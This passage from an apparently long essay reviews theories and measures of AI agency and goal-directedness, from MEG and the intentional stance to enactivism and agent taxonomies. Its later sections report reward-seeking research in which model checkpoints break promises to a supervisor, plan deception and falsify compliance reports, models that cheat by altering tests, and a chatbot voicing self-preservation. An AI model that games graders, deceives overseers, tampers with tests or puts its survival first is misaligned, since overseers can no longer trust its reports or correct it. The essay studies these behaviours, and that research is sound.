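A mouse that flees the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with $\beta=-\ln 2$. This is because the measure is meant to show how unlikely it is that the mouse's results with the cheese are an accident, and consistent avoidance isn't an accident either. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead give a negative score to a policy that does worse than chance.

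Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving $\beta$ gives the same predictions. But the maximum score grows with the number of decisions, reaching 6.9 nats for ten two-way choices, so a system that makes more decisions can score higher without being any more consistent. We should therefore be careful about comparing scores from tasks with different numbers of decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system has no goal-directedness towards anything it can't affect. If nothing the mouse does can change tomorrow's weather, every policy gives the same chance of sunshine. The most random of these policies is to act at random, so assuming that the mouse's goal is sunshine predicts its behaviour no better than random guessing. Even a mouse that ran left every morning would score zero for sunshine.

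Another of their results is that an agent will seem at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week if everything it can do about next week has to work through the state of the world tomorrow. Evaluators therefore don't have to wait a week to find evidence of a goal, but they can't tell from the score alone which of the two the agent is ultimately pursuing. Kenton and colleagues' method of breaking causal links is better suited to finding that out.

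MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a small grid where an agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. A good policy scored 2.4 nats when 10% of its moves were random and 0.2 when 50% were. Making the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four lowered the best policy's score from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies succeed at an easy task by chance.

They then stopped specifying the goal and had an algorithm search for one that predicted the behaviour well. The score stayed between 32 and 35 for every size of target. With the larger target, the best policy headed for the nearest squares, and a goal that included only those squares predicted its moves much better than the goal they had specified.

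### Three answers for a thermostat

Each test gives a different result for a reliable thermostat. Orseau and colleagues consider it borderline because the rule and the goal are about equally simple. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, it isn't an agent, at least when considered without its designers. If the candidate goal is a room near the target temperature, MEG gives the thermostat the highest possible score, 0.69 nats for each choice between on and off, because the goal predicts every choice correctly. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets the same score per decision.

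The tests disagree because they measure different things. MEG measures how consistently a system's behaviour serves an outcome under the observed conditions. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the behaviour would adapt to keep serving that outcome if conditions changed, which is closer to the intuition about the blocked passage. Orseau and colleagues ask whether a goal gives an observer a worthwhile shortcut compared with a rule.

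MacDermott and colleagues recognise this limitation. MEG can change a great deal when a system moves to a new setting, and a goal may predict behaviour well only because it usually coincides with the real one. They suggest measuring MEG after interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues. But they criticise Kenton and colleagues' procedure because it gives only a yes or a no, and because the answer depends on which parts of the causal model the researcher labels as mechanisms. For example, the same mouse counts as an agent if the researcher uses these labels but not if the researcher omits them.

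Combining the two approaches would probably give the best test of agency, meaning behaviour that is organised around outcomes and adapts when circumstances change. A thermostat would score highly in an ordinary room but badly if its heater were replaced with a cooler.

### How much depends on the description

Suppose a program is equally likely to be told to sort a list in ascending or descending order, and always obeys. If we measure its goal-directedness towards the order of the list alone, MEG is zero, because half the lists end up in each order. If we include the instruction in the goal, so that success means a list in the requested order, MEG is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about any system that takes its goal as an input, which includes most language-model agents. An evaluator who left out the instructions could easily conclude that an obedient agent had no goals.

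We can also make the score uselessly high. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, because we can define its goal as doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. They treat MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides about a system, and warn that a low score doesn't prove the system has no goal.

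Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems of this kind that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than another for getting cheese, so nothing distinguishes a mouse searching for it from one wandering. They also imagine that a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

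These two cases are only a minor problem for MEG. It gives both mice a score of zero because no choice changes the result, which is a reasonable way to record that their behaviour there provides no evidence. An evaluator can test whether the first mouse is looking for cheese by putting some in the maze.

Their objection about the precision of goals is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, any food, or relief from hunger. All of these fit its behaviour. Replacing the cheese with bread would rule out some of them, but some more detailed description would always still fit, such as wanting food only on weekdays. Rajcic and Søgaard worry about the same ambiguity in a language model that seems to be blocking people's access to its own weights.

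No experiment can exclude every possible description, but the same limit applies to most claims about causes. A doctor can find that a drug lowers blood pressure without testing it on every day of the week. An evaluator needs to test the alternatives that would lead to different decisions. For example, someone protecting a cheese shop from a mouse needs to know whether it would also go for bread, but not whether it prefers mozzarella to cheddar.

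Rajcic and Søgaard also introduce a second mouse. If the two are competing and one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or just have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, we have to model what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An evaluator can avoid this by treating the other mouse as part of the environment, but only if that mouse doesn't adapt to the first one. This is an obstacle to measuring AI agents that work in teams or negotiate with people.

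Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the system would settle the question. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than guessing, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment is too limited to support that conclusion for AI agents. The small networks only sorted data points into classes and did not act on anything, and information that is hard to read from weights may be easier to find in a network's activity while it runs.

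### Choosing a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that agency depends on a reference frame. It takes four conditions for agency from earlier work in philosophy and biology, and argues that applying each one requires a choice that the system's own properties don't determine. These choices together make up the reference frame.

An agent must be an individual, with a boundary between itself and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the world. We face the same choice with a coding agent, which can remember a failed attempt only if we count the scaffold as part of the agent.

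An agent must also be the source of its actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings and a wall is not when a wrecking ball knocks it down. Kenton and colleagues' method can help with such judgements, but they acknowledge that its results depend on which variables the researcher includes. For example, if the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal.

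Requiring an agent to have a goal raises the same problem as Shoham's cooperative light switch, because we could also say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

Finally, an agent must adapt its behaviour to what it observes. A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, but always in the same way to the same input. Whether this counts as adapting depends on which changes in behaviour we consider relevant. The same difficulty arises for a language-model agent whose parameters don't change.

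Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof and a precise definition of a reference frame to later work. Most of their examples are convincing, but they call the choices that define a frame arbitrary, and a measurement can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger walking through a train moves at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and perhaps 105 relative to the track. Both figures are objective, and everyone who uses the same frame will agree on them. Physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, but researchers have nothing similar for agency. Until they do, anyone who reports an agency score should say where they drew the boundary and which goals they considered.

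Dung also rejects the view that goal-directedness exists only relative to an interpreter. Dung follows Dennett in attributing goals where this is useful for prediction, but holds that minimal goal-directedness consists in "objective patterns of behavior" that this approach lets us see. For example, whether a mouse finds another route after we block the first one is a fact about the mouse and doesn't depend on our choice to look for this pattern.

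Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions, but they would prefer to observe AI systems in realistic simulations. There, researchers can see whether a system persists or changes course without having to define its goals first. The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than their title suggests, because one would also test Dung's definition by blocking a route in a simulation.

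### Agency as something people attribute

Some social scientists object to the idea of measuring agency in a system. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency is a status that people give to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social situations, rather than a property of an individual. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". On this view, researchers should study when and why people start to treat something as an agent.

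There is good evidence that attributions of agency vary. Timaite and Castelle cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others didn't. They also describe languages whose grammar marks the active participant in an event, which lets anthropologists observe whom speakers treat as an agent and in what circumstances.

They also worry that if a company persuades the public that its product has more and more agency, the company may find it easier to blame the product when something goes wrong. They suggest that regulators could instead treat the status of agent as a kind of social licence.

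It is useful to study when people call a system an agent, particularly for courts and regulators, but this can't replace testing how the system behaves. If two people disagree about whether the same chatbot is an agent, either at least one of them is describing its behaviour inaccurately or they mean different things by the word. An operator who blocks the command a coding agent usually uses to delete a file needs to know whether it will look for another way to delete it, and that doesn't depend on what anyone calls the system. The argument about blame is a good reason to be careful with the word "agent" in advertising and law, but it isn't evidence that all systems are alike in how far their behaviour is organised around outcomes.

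Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, think that agency is a real property but deny that current AI systems have it. They consider a bacterium a basic agent because it constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They argue that AI systems only optimise objectives people gave them, so the systems' goal-directedness is "more apparent than real".

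But a bacterium didn't choose its goal either, since natural selection shaped it to survive. Formosa and colleagues could reply that the bacterium maintains its own existence, while a program has nothing comparable at stake. This may well matter for whether a system has a goal of its own, but behaviour can be organised around an outcome wherever the goal came from. Formosa and colleagues also say that systems such as ChatGPT can't learn from experience in real time or adapt to new contexts. This fits a chatbot answering a single message better than an agent that reads an error report and changes its plan.

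### Testing language-model agents

Researchers have mostly tried the formal tests on mice, grids and thought experiments. Wilson and colleagues, who doubt that autonomy and goal-directedness are enough to define agency, demonstrate their own measure, empowerment, in a small T-shaped maze. Empowerment is how much influence an agent's choice of action has over what it expects to observe next. If four actions lead reliably to four different observations, empowerment is two bits, and if they all lead to the same one, it is zero. This is a useful measure of how much control a system has, but it can't show by itself that behaviour is organised around an outcome, because a system could have a great deal of control and use it at random.

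Researchers have also begun to test language-model agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines several kinds of evidence. The researchers give the agent standard capability tests and compare its actions with the best possible policy. They then make controlled changes to the environment to see whether the agent still pursues its goal, and set tasks with several goals, including some that matter only as steps towards others. They also train probes, which are simple models trained to read information from the network's internal states.

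An agent pursuing a goal may still take a poor route because it can't work out a better one, so a low score is hard to interpret without tests of its capabilities. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare an agent's performance with what it could have achieved given its measured abilities.

The changes to the environment are closer to the intuition about the blocked passage, and developers can apply the same idea to ordinary work. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes a test fail. The evaluator can rename a file the agent needs or remove one of its tools. If the agent finds the renamed file or manages without the tool, this shows that its behaviour is organised around some outcome and not just a fixed series of steps.

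Even when an agent's behaviour is organised around an outcome, it may be unclear which one. An agent trying to remove a bug usually takes the same actions as one trying to make the test pass, so an evaluator who watches only normal work can't tell the two goals apart, however many runs they collect. They would have to create a situation in which the goals lead to different actions, for example by allowing the agent to edit the test. If the agent repairs the code when the test is locked but rewrites the test when it isn't, "make the test pass" better describes its goal.

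## Whether agency requires wants

An agent that rewrites a test so that its code passes is pursuing an outcome, but it may not want the test to pass. A want here means a goal that is the system's own and guides it across situations, beyond the instruction someone gave it. People who call an AI system agentic but deny that it wants anything may be making any of three claims.

People who say an AI system has no wants may mean that it pursues only the goals people assign to it. If a user asks a coding agent to speed up a program and an hour later asks it to undo the changes, the agent does the second task as readily as the first. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that people still set most AI systems' goals, while the systems work out sub-goals and plans. They add that agency doesn't require goals to be assigned by someone else, because people and other animals form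 and revise their own final goals.

A system might also have goals but no desires. A chess program aims at checkmate in every game without anyone telling it to, but it can use that aim only to play chess. A desire usually combines with whatever else its owner knows. Someone who wants coffee can use the news that a café has opened, that the kettle is broken or that a colleague is going out.

The system may also have desires without feelings. A state inside it could direct its planning, compete with its other aims and stop driving it once it succeeded, without any felt longing or satisfaction. Dung's account of agency assumes that a being can act for reasons without being conscious, an assumption Dung acknowledges is controversial.

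These claims require different evidence. An evaluator can change the instructions to find out whether a goal is merely assigned, but there is no agreed test for feeling.

### Wanting as a pattern in behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance is both a strategy for predicting behaviour and a theory of what wanting is. Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, or we can rely on its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. We can also take the intentional stance, which means assuming it has certain beliefs and goals and working out what it should do given them. If this third strategy works reliably in many kinds of situation, then on Dennett's view the system has those beliefs and goals, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

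People already attribute wants to each other without examining brains, and it would be odd to stop saying that a friend wants dinner because neuroscientists found an unexpected mechanism in the friend's brain. A theory that required one mechanism might also rule out wants in an octopus merely because its nervous system differs from ours.

By this standard, many AI systems have wants, even obedient ones, because "it wants to do what the user asks" predicts an obedient agent's behavior well. This complicates the definition of a want as something beyond an instruction. An obedient agent drops each task when its instructions change, but its general aim of following instructions would persist.

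Critics of Dennett object that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Russell and Norvig imagine a chess player that looks up every move in a gigantic table. An observer who assumed its goal was to win could predict its moves as well as those of a program that calculates. A defender of Dennett can reply that nobody could build such a table for anything as varied as office work, so in practice only systems with a suitable internal organisation will behave as if they had goals. This is probably true, but it is also a reason to examine that organisation.

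### Desires that cause behaviour

Philosophers commonly explain agency in terms of desires and beliefs that are both the causes of actions and the reasons for them (Liljeholm, 2021). Donald Davidson gave this standard theory of action its best-known form in 1963.

Suppose Ana wants to see an old friend and to put off her tax return. Going to a party would let her do both, and either desire would lead us to expect her there. But she may have gone only to see the friend. Davidson argued that this desire is her reason for going because it caused her to go. If so, a desire is more than a useful way to predict behaviour, since both desires predict the same action. Dennett could answer that we would find out which desire moved her by asking whether she would still have gone if the friend had cancelled, which is again a question about behaviour. On either theory, the practical way to identify her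 reason is to change one thing at a time and watch what happens.

A desire can cause behaviour without making it intentional, as Davidson recognised. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a companion on the rope, and this desire is so unnerving that the climber's grip loosens. The desire caused the companion's fall, but the climber didn't let go on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about how to exclude such cases from an account of intentional action.

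If Davidson is right, we need to know what goes on inside a language model. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines two requirements for beliefs and desires: internal states that represent the world, and stable dispositions to act. It finds strong evidence of representation. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They could then use probes of the model's internal activity to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

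The evidence for desires is weaker. It depends on whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough that pursuit of a goal best explains them. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive evidence.

Dung adds a stricter requirement that reasons must belong to the system as a whole. Your brain calculates how to move your fingers when you pick up a cup, but you can't reflect on these calculations and they aren't your reasons for picking it up. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can examine its reasons and endorse or reject them, but leaves open whether less sophisticated abilities would also be enough. They probably would, since a cat stalking a bird seems to want it, and few people would say that this depends on whether the cat can reflect on its reasons.

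### Stored values and calculated values

The philosopher Patrick Butlin gives a less demanding account in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), starting from how machines learn. He builds on Fred Dretske's view that behaviour becomes action when a system learns to produce it in response to an internal state because of what that state indicates. For example, a bird that learns to peck at red pellets has a visual state that indicates red pellets, and learning connects this state to pecking.

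AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets Dretske's conditions too. It learns to answer "panda" when its internal activity indicates a panda, yet it doesn't seem to be an agent. Butlin's explanation is that AlexNet's answer doesn't affect which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system's actions change the situations it meets later, so it can learn to do things that are useful only for what they make possible. Butlin argues that this kind of learning gives a system goals, whereas AlexNet only performs a function, as a heart does.

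One common method, Q-learning, stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, the system adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

$$\text{error}=R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $a'$ is the action with the highest estimate there. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

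Suppose a robot in a hallway can turn left for a reward of 1 or right into a kitchen for no reward. In the kitchen it can open a cupboard that contains a reward of 10. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and suppose the robot starts with estimates of zero and corrects each one by the full error. When it first opens the cupboard, its estimate for doing so rises to 10. The next time it turns right in the hallway, the error is $0+0.9\times10-0=9$, so its estimate for turning right rises to 9. From then on it turns right instead of taking the reward on the left.

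Suppose someone empties the cupboard and tells the robot. The stored 9 doesn't record what the reward was or where it came from, so the robot can't use the news. It turns right, opens the empty cupboard and lowers its estimate for the cupboard to zero. It turns right again on its second trip, and only then lowers its estimate for turning right. On the third trip it turns left.

This is habitual control, in which a system relies on stored values of actions. Under goal-directed control, a system separately represents what each action leads to and how valuable each outcome is, then calculates which action is best. A goal-directed robot would turn left as soon as it learned that the cupboard was empty. Psychologists test for this difference in animals by making a food unappealing and seeing whether the animal keeps working for it.

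Goal-directed control is narrower than goal-directedness as measures such as MEG define it. As long as the cupboard stays full, both robots turn right every time, so they would get the same score on such a measure.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The reward in the cupboard counts in favour of turning right, and the second robot turns right because it represents that fact. If the fact changes and the robot learns of it, the robot's action changes too. Dung replies that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, and that philosophers often mean something more demanding by acting for reasons.

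Others think Butlin's condition is already too strict. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* argues that systems can have intent even if they learn without a model of the world. The 2025 article takes "System 1" from psychology, where it refers to fast, automatic thinking. The argument has some merit, since an experienced driver brakes for a child intentionally without first comparing the options.

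Butlin distinguishes learners with goals from learners without them, and language models don't fit neatly into either group. When a model first learns to predict text, its predictions don't determine which passage it sees next, so it resembles AlexNet. If developers later use reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, the model can learn to choose actions for what those actions make possible. In the abstract of *The agency in language agents*, Butlin responds to an argument that some agents built from language models have beliefs and desires by saying that it is "not obvious that they are agents at all".

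### A body to maintain

Enactivists explain the mind through the activity of living bodies, and they would deny that either robot wants anything. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison. Sugar is good for it because without food it stops rebuilding itself and dies. The bacterium's own survival therefore sets the standard by which its behaviour succeeds or fails. An engineer chose the robot's reward, and nothing happens to the robot if it never receives any more.

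Some enactivists set three conditions for agency: an agent produces and maintains itself as an individual, it is the main source of its exchanges with its surroundings, and it regulates those exchanges by norms that arise from its own activity. Language models do badly on all three. A model's activity doesn't create or repair its parameters, it normally produces text only in response to input, and people decided during training what counted as a good answer.

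Enactivism explains why anything should matter to a system better than rival accounts do. It also easily rules out Shoham's cooperative light switch as an agent, because a light switch has nothing at stake.

The step from needing things to wanting them is harder to justify. A person on hunger strike may want a change in the law more than food. An enactivist can reply that people also maintain habits, relationships and ways of life, and that their wants come from these as well as from bodily needs. But if a way of life can play the role that metabolism plays in a bacterium, it is harder to rule out that an artificial system could have something similar. A robot that had to find its own electricity and repair its own parts would be a useful test case. Enactivists would have to either accept that self-maintenance gives it wants or explain what else biology contributes.

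### Characters and the model that produces them

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it "would probably choose" its own survival over the user's if it had to pick one. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain such remarks without supposing that the model wanted to survive. Novels, interviews and films are full of people who fear death and machines that defend themselves, so a model trained to continue text can produce a character who talks like them. The character has wants in the way that Macbeth wants to be king, but the underlying model has none, not even simulated ones.

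A range of characters remains possible throughout a conversation with the model, and each reply narrows the range. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot is supposed to think of an object and a person tries to guess it. If the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, so it can't have chosen one at the start.

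Dung, by contrast, thinks we can best predict a sufficiently complex base model, one trained only on text, by attributing to it the goal of accurate prediction. The role-play view seems stronger here, even by Dung's own standard. A base model produces one prediction after another and does nothing to keep its accuracy high, so it looks much like a pocket calculator, which Dung doesn't count as goal-directed.

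On the role-play view, a chatbot can therefore behave as if it had wants, even though nobody has them. Shanahan and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from this, because if a chatbot with access to email and a bank account plays a swindler, the victim still loses real money.

They were writing mainly about base models, and say it is unclear how far their account applies after reinforcement learning has shaped a model's behaviour. Shanahan's later paper *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between playing a character with desires and having desires. If a character kept the same aims through months of varied work, it would be hard to say what it lacked other than feeling. It is unclear how many current systems are that consistent. Perrier and Bennett argue in *Position* (2025) that agents built on language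 models inherit the models' unpredictability and vulnerability to manipulation, and that people shouldn't presume these agents can sustain coherent goals.

### Goals, knowledge and planning in separate parts

These theories all concern whether a single agent has wants. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas propose instead that different components can supply the four parts of agency, which are goals, the ability to act, knowledge of the situation and the ability to plan. These parts are hard to separate in a person, but organisations routinely divide them up. In a charity that delivers vaccines to remote villages, the trustees might set the aim, a local office report which roads are open, a computer program choose the routes and drivers make the deliveries. The program could plan a brewery's deliveries equally well, and it does not need to want people vaccinated to plan the charity's.

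An agent built on a language model can work in much the same way. The user writes the goal, web searches supply some of the knowledge, the model plans, and the scaffold carries out the commands. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes such systems as a predictive core joined to an engineered runtime. It contrasts them with brains, which are fundamentally organised to control a body, with prediction as a by-product. The join makes it easier to swap tools and supervise the system, but it is also a bottleneck because all control has to pass through it.

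Suppose someone replaces an AI system's written goal and the whole system immediately starts working towards the new one. The system has agency in the behavioural sense, because its behaviour is organised around an outcome and adapts to circumstances. But the goal came from outside the system, which stops pursuing it when the instruction changes. So agency of this kind doesn't require wants. A follower of Davidson could say that the desire behind the behaviour belongs to the user, which is compatible with the AI system having none.

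In real systems, the ability to plan may be hard to separate from wants. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas worry that it may be difficult to build a strong general planning component without accidentally giving it aims that distort its plans, much as commissions might distort a financial adviser's recommendations.

### An experiment on what models learn to pursue

A learned aim is hard to detect when it usually leads to the same behaviour as the assigned task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examine OpenAI models for one such aim, reward-seeking. Most of the team work at OpenAI or at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

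Højmark and colleagues studied reinforcement learning in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers intend or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The researchers call the second outcome reward-seeking.

To find out which a model had learned, Højmark and colleagues changed what it believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and the other copy's stated the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, never a model acting on them, so neither copy could imitate an example. Putting the same claims in a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

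Both copies then wrote code. If $f$ is a feature such as double quotation marks, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

$R$ is how often the code has the feature. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers the feature and the other authority $D$ prefers the alternative. In the second, their preferences are swapped. If the two copies used double quotation marks 90% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. For many comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds so that changes near 0% or 100% don't look misleadingly small.

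The method works only if the two authorities' preferences conflict. When the documents described only one authority's preference, models sometimes inferred that the others shared it, and the method couldn't identify whom a model was trying to please.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average, which they attribute to weak training of that version. The method may therefore be more reliable for comparing models than for establishing whom a single model favours.

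They then applied it to four checkpoints, copies saved at successive stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

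Another experiment involved honesty. To finish a programming task, the model needed a certain tool, but it first had to promise a supervisor never to use it. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set swapped the two. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
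|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a compliance report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

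The results look much as the belief-and-desire theory would predict. Højmark and colleagues tried to change only beliefs about what each authority preferred, and the late checkpoint's behaviour changed as it would if the model wanted the grader's approval. A stored habit of using double quotation marks can't explain why two copies of the same model changed in opposite directions. The late checkpoint had apparently learned something more general, which could combine with new information and often outweighed what it believed its developers wanted. No user had told it to please a grader. What it learned meets much of the definition of a want, at least on tasks like these.

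The evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the size of the increase varied between evaluations. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

Even if the measurements are right, they don't show the model's ultimate aim. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a desire for a high score on the current task is only one possibility, and that some similar motivations are at least as plausible. A defender of the role-play view could add that training had produced a character, like a student who cares only about marks. The experiment also provides no evidence on whether the model feels anything.

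The late checkpoint may have misjudged what its assignment was. In one transcript, it reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, then made the promise while planning to break it. This could reflect a want for approval, or a mistaken conclusion that passing the tests was the real job. A goal that persisted after the assignment ended would be better evidence of a want. In October 2026, OpenAI similarly could not decide whether some of its agents' misbehaviour was just excessive persistence at the assigned task.

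## Definitions that combine the properties, in research, law and contracts

Most definitions of an AI agent or of AGI refer to several of the four properties at once. Feng and colleagues treat agency and autonomy as separate properties, but other researchers make autonomy a part of agency. If autonomy is part of agency, an operator can make a system more of an agent just by leaving it to run unsupervised.

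### Autonomy as a part of agency

Dung describes agency along five dimensions: autonomy, goal-directedness, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Efficacy is how much a system can affect the world without a person acting on its output. Planning is how far ahead it can coordinate its decisions, and intentionality is the ability to act for reasons.

Dung requires at least minimal goal-directedness for a score above zero on any of the other four. A robot that picks its movements at random therefore scores zero on all four, even if it runs without help and can open doors. That seems right for agency but odd for autonomy, because a robot that has wandered an office unattended all week has operated without people, whether or not it had a goal.

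Above that minimum, Dung considers the other four dimensions conceptually independent, so a system could score high on any of them and low on the rest. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lacks efficacy but scores high on everything else. But Dung's scales for efficacy and autonomy overlap. A system has high efficacy if it acts successfully on the physical world without human assistance or monitoring, and it is autonomous to the extent that it functions without outside intervention. If nobody watches and corrects a warehouse's robots any longer, the robots may score higher on both dimensions without having changed.

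Other researchers divide agency differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, sort existing tests of agents under five headings, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four:

| | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Lassiter and Bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from people | Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Effect on the world | Efficacy | Efficacy | Environmental interaction |
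| Goals | Goal-directedness, planning | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behaviour |
| Range of tasks | | Generality | |
| Learning | Part of autonomy | | Learning and adaptation |
| Consistency over time | | | Temporal coherence |
| Acting for reasons | Intentionality | | |

All three lists contain autonomy, goals and some effect on the world. Only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as part of agency, and they say that some of the definitions they surveyed don't mention it. None of the lists has a separate entry for how well a system does its task.

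AI companies also emphasise different properties. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which mainly emphasises autonomy. A script that backs up someone's files every night would fit this description. Anthropic describes agents as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. This description would exclude the script because it concerns how the system decides what to do next.

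One word for a combination of properties can be useful, for example if a regulator thinks the combination is what makes a system dangerous. The drawback is that some apparent discoveries are then true by definition. If low supervision is part of what "agentic" means, researchers don't need data to show that more agentic systems tend to have less supervision.

### Four scores for four systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define AI agents as systems that can pursue goals in several domains with little outside control, through actions of growing complexity and consequence. They give each of their four properties a scale from 0 to 5 and apply the scales to four systems. The scores date from 2025 and are now of historical interest:

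| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car scores 4 for autonomy because it drives through real traffic without human control, although it may signal a remote person for help in unusual cases. It scores only 2 for generality because all its tasks are part of driving. ChatGPT-3.5 scores lower than the car in the first three columns and higher in the last. AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 in autonomy and lower in everything else.

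Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency overall than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Applied to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores, the rule ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo above AlphaGo. It does not rank the other three of the six possible pairs.

The scales are ordinal, so the numbers give the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Nobody has shown that the step from one group of related tasks to several groups is as large as the step from 2 to 3 in autonomy. Adding up the scores would rank all four systems, with 14 for Waymo, 13 for Claude, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 7 for AlphaGo. But we could just as well number the six levels of generality 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. Claude's total would then be 15, ahead of Waymo's 14, although no system had changed level. Dung's rule gives the same results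 with either numbering because it uses only the order.

The efficacy score has a similar problem because it combines how much a system can change with where it acts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same score, 3, to constrained influence on the physical world, intermediate influence through people, and comprehensive control of a simulation. A robot that can move a few cups in a real kitchen therefore gets the same score as a program that controls everything in a video game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as a heuristic and expect the weights to need adjusting.

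Their three types of environment also leave out much of what software agents do. In a "mediated" environment, a system affects the real world only through people who read its output. In a "physical" one, it handles material objects. An agent that deletes a company's customer database fits neither description, because it affects the real world directly without handling material objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude mostly in the mediated category but note that it can act more directly through computer operations.

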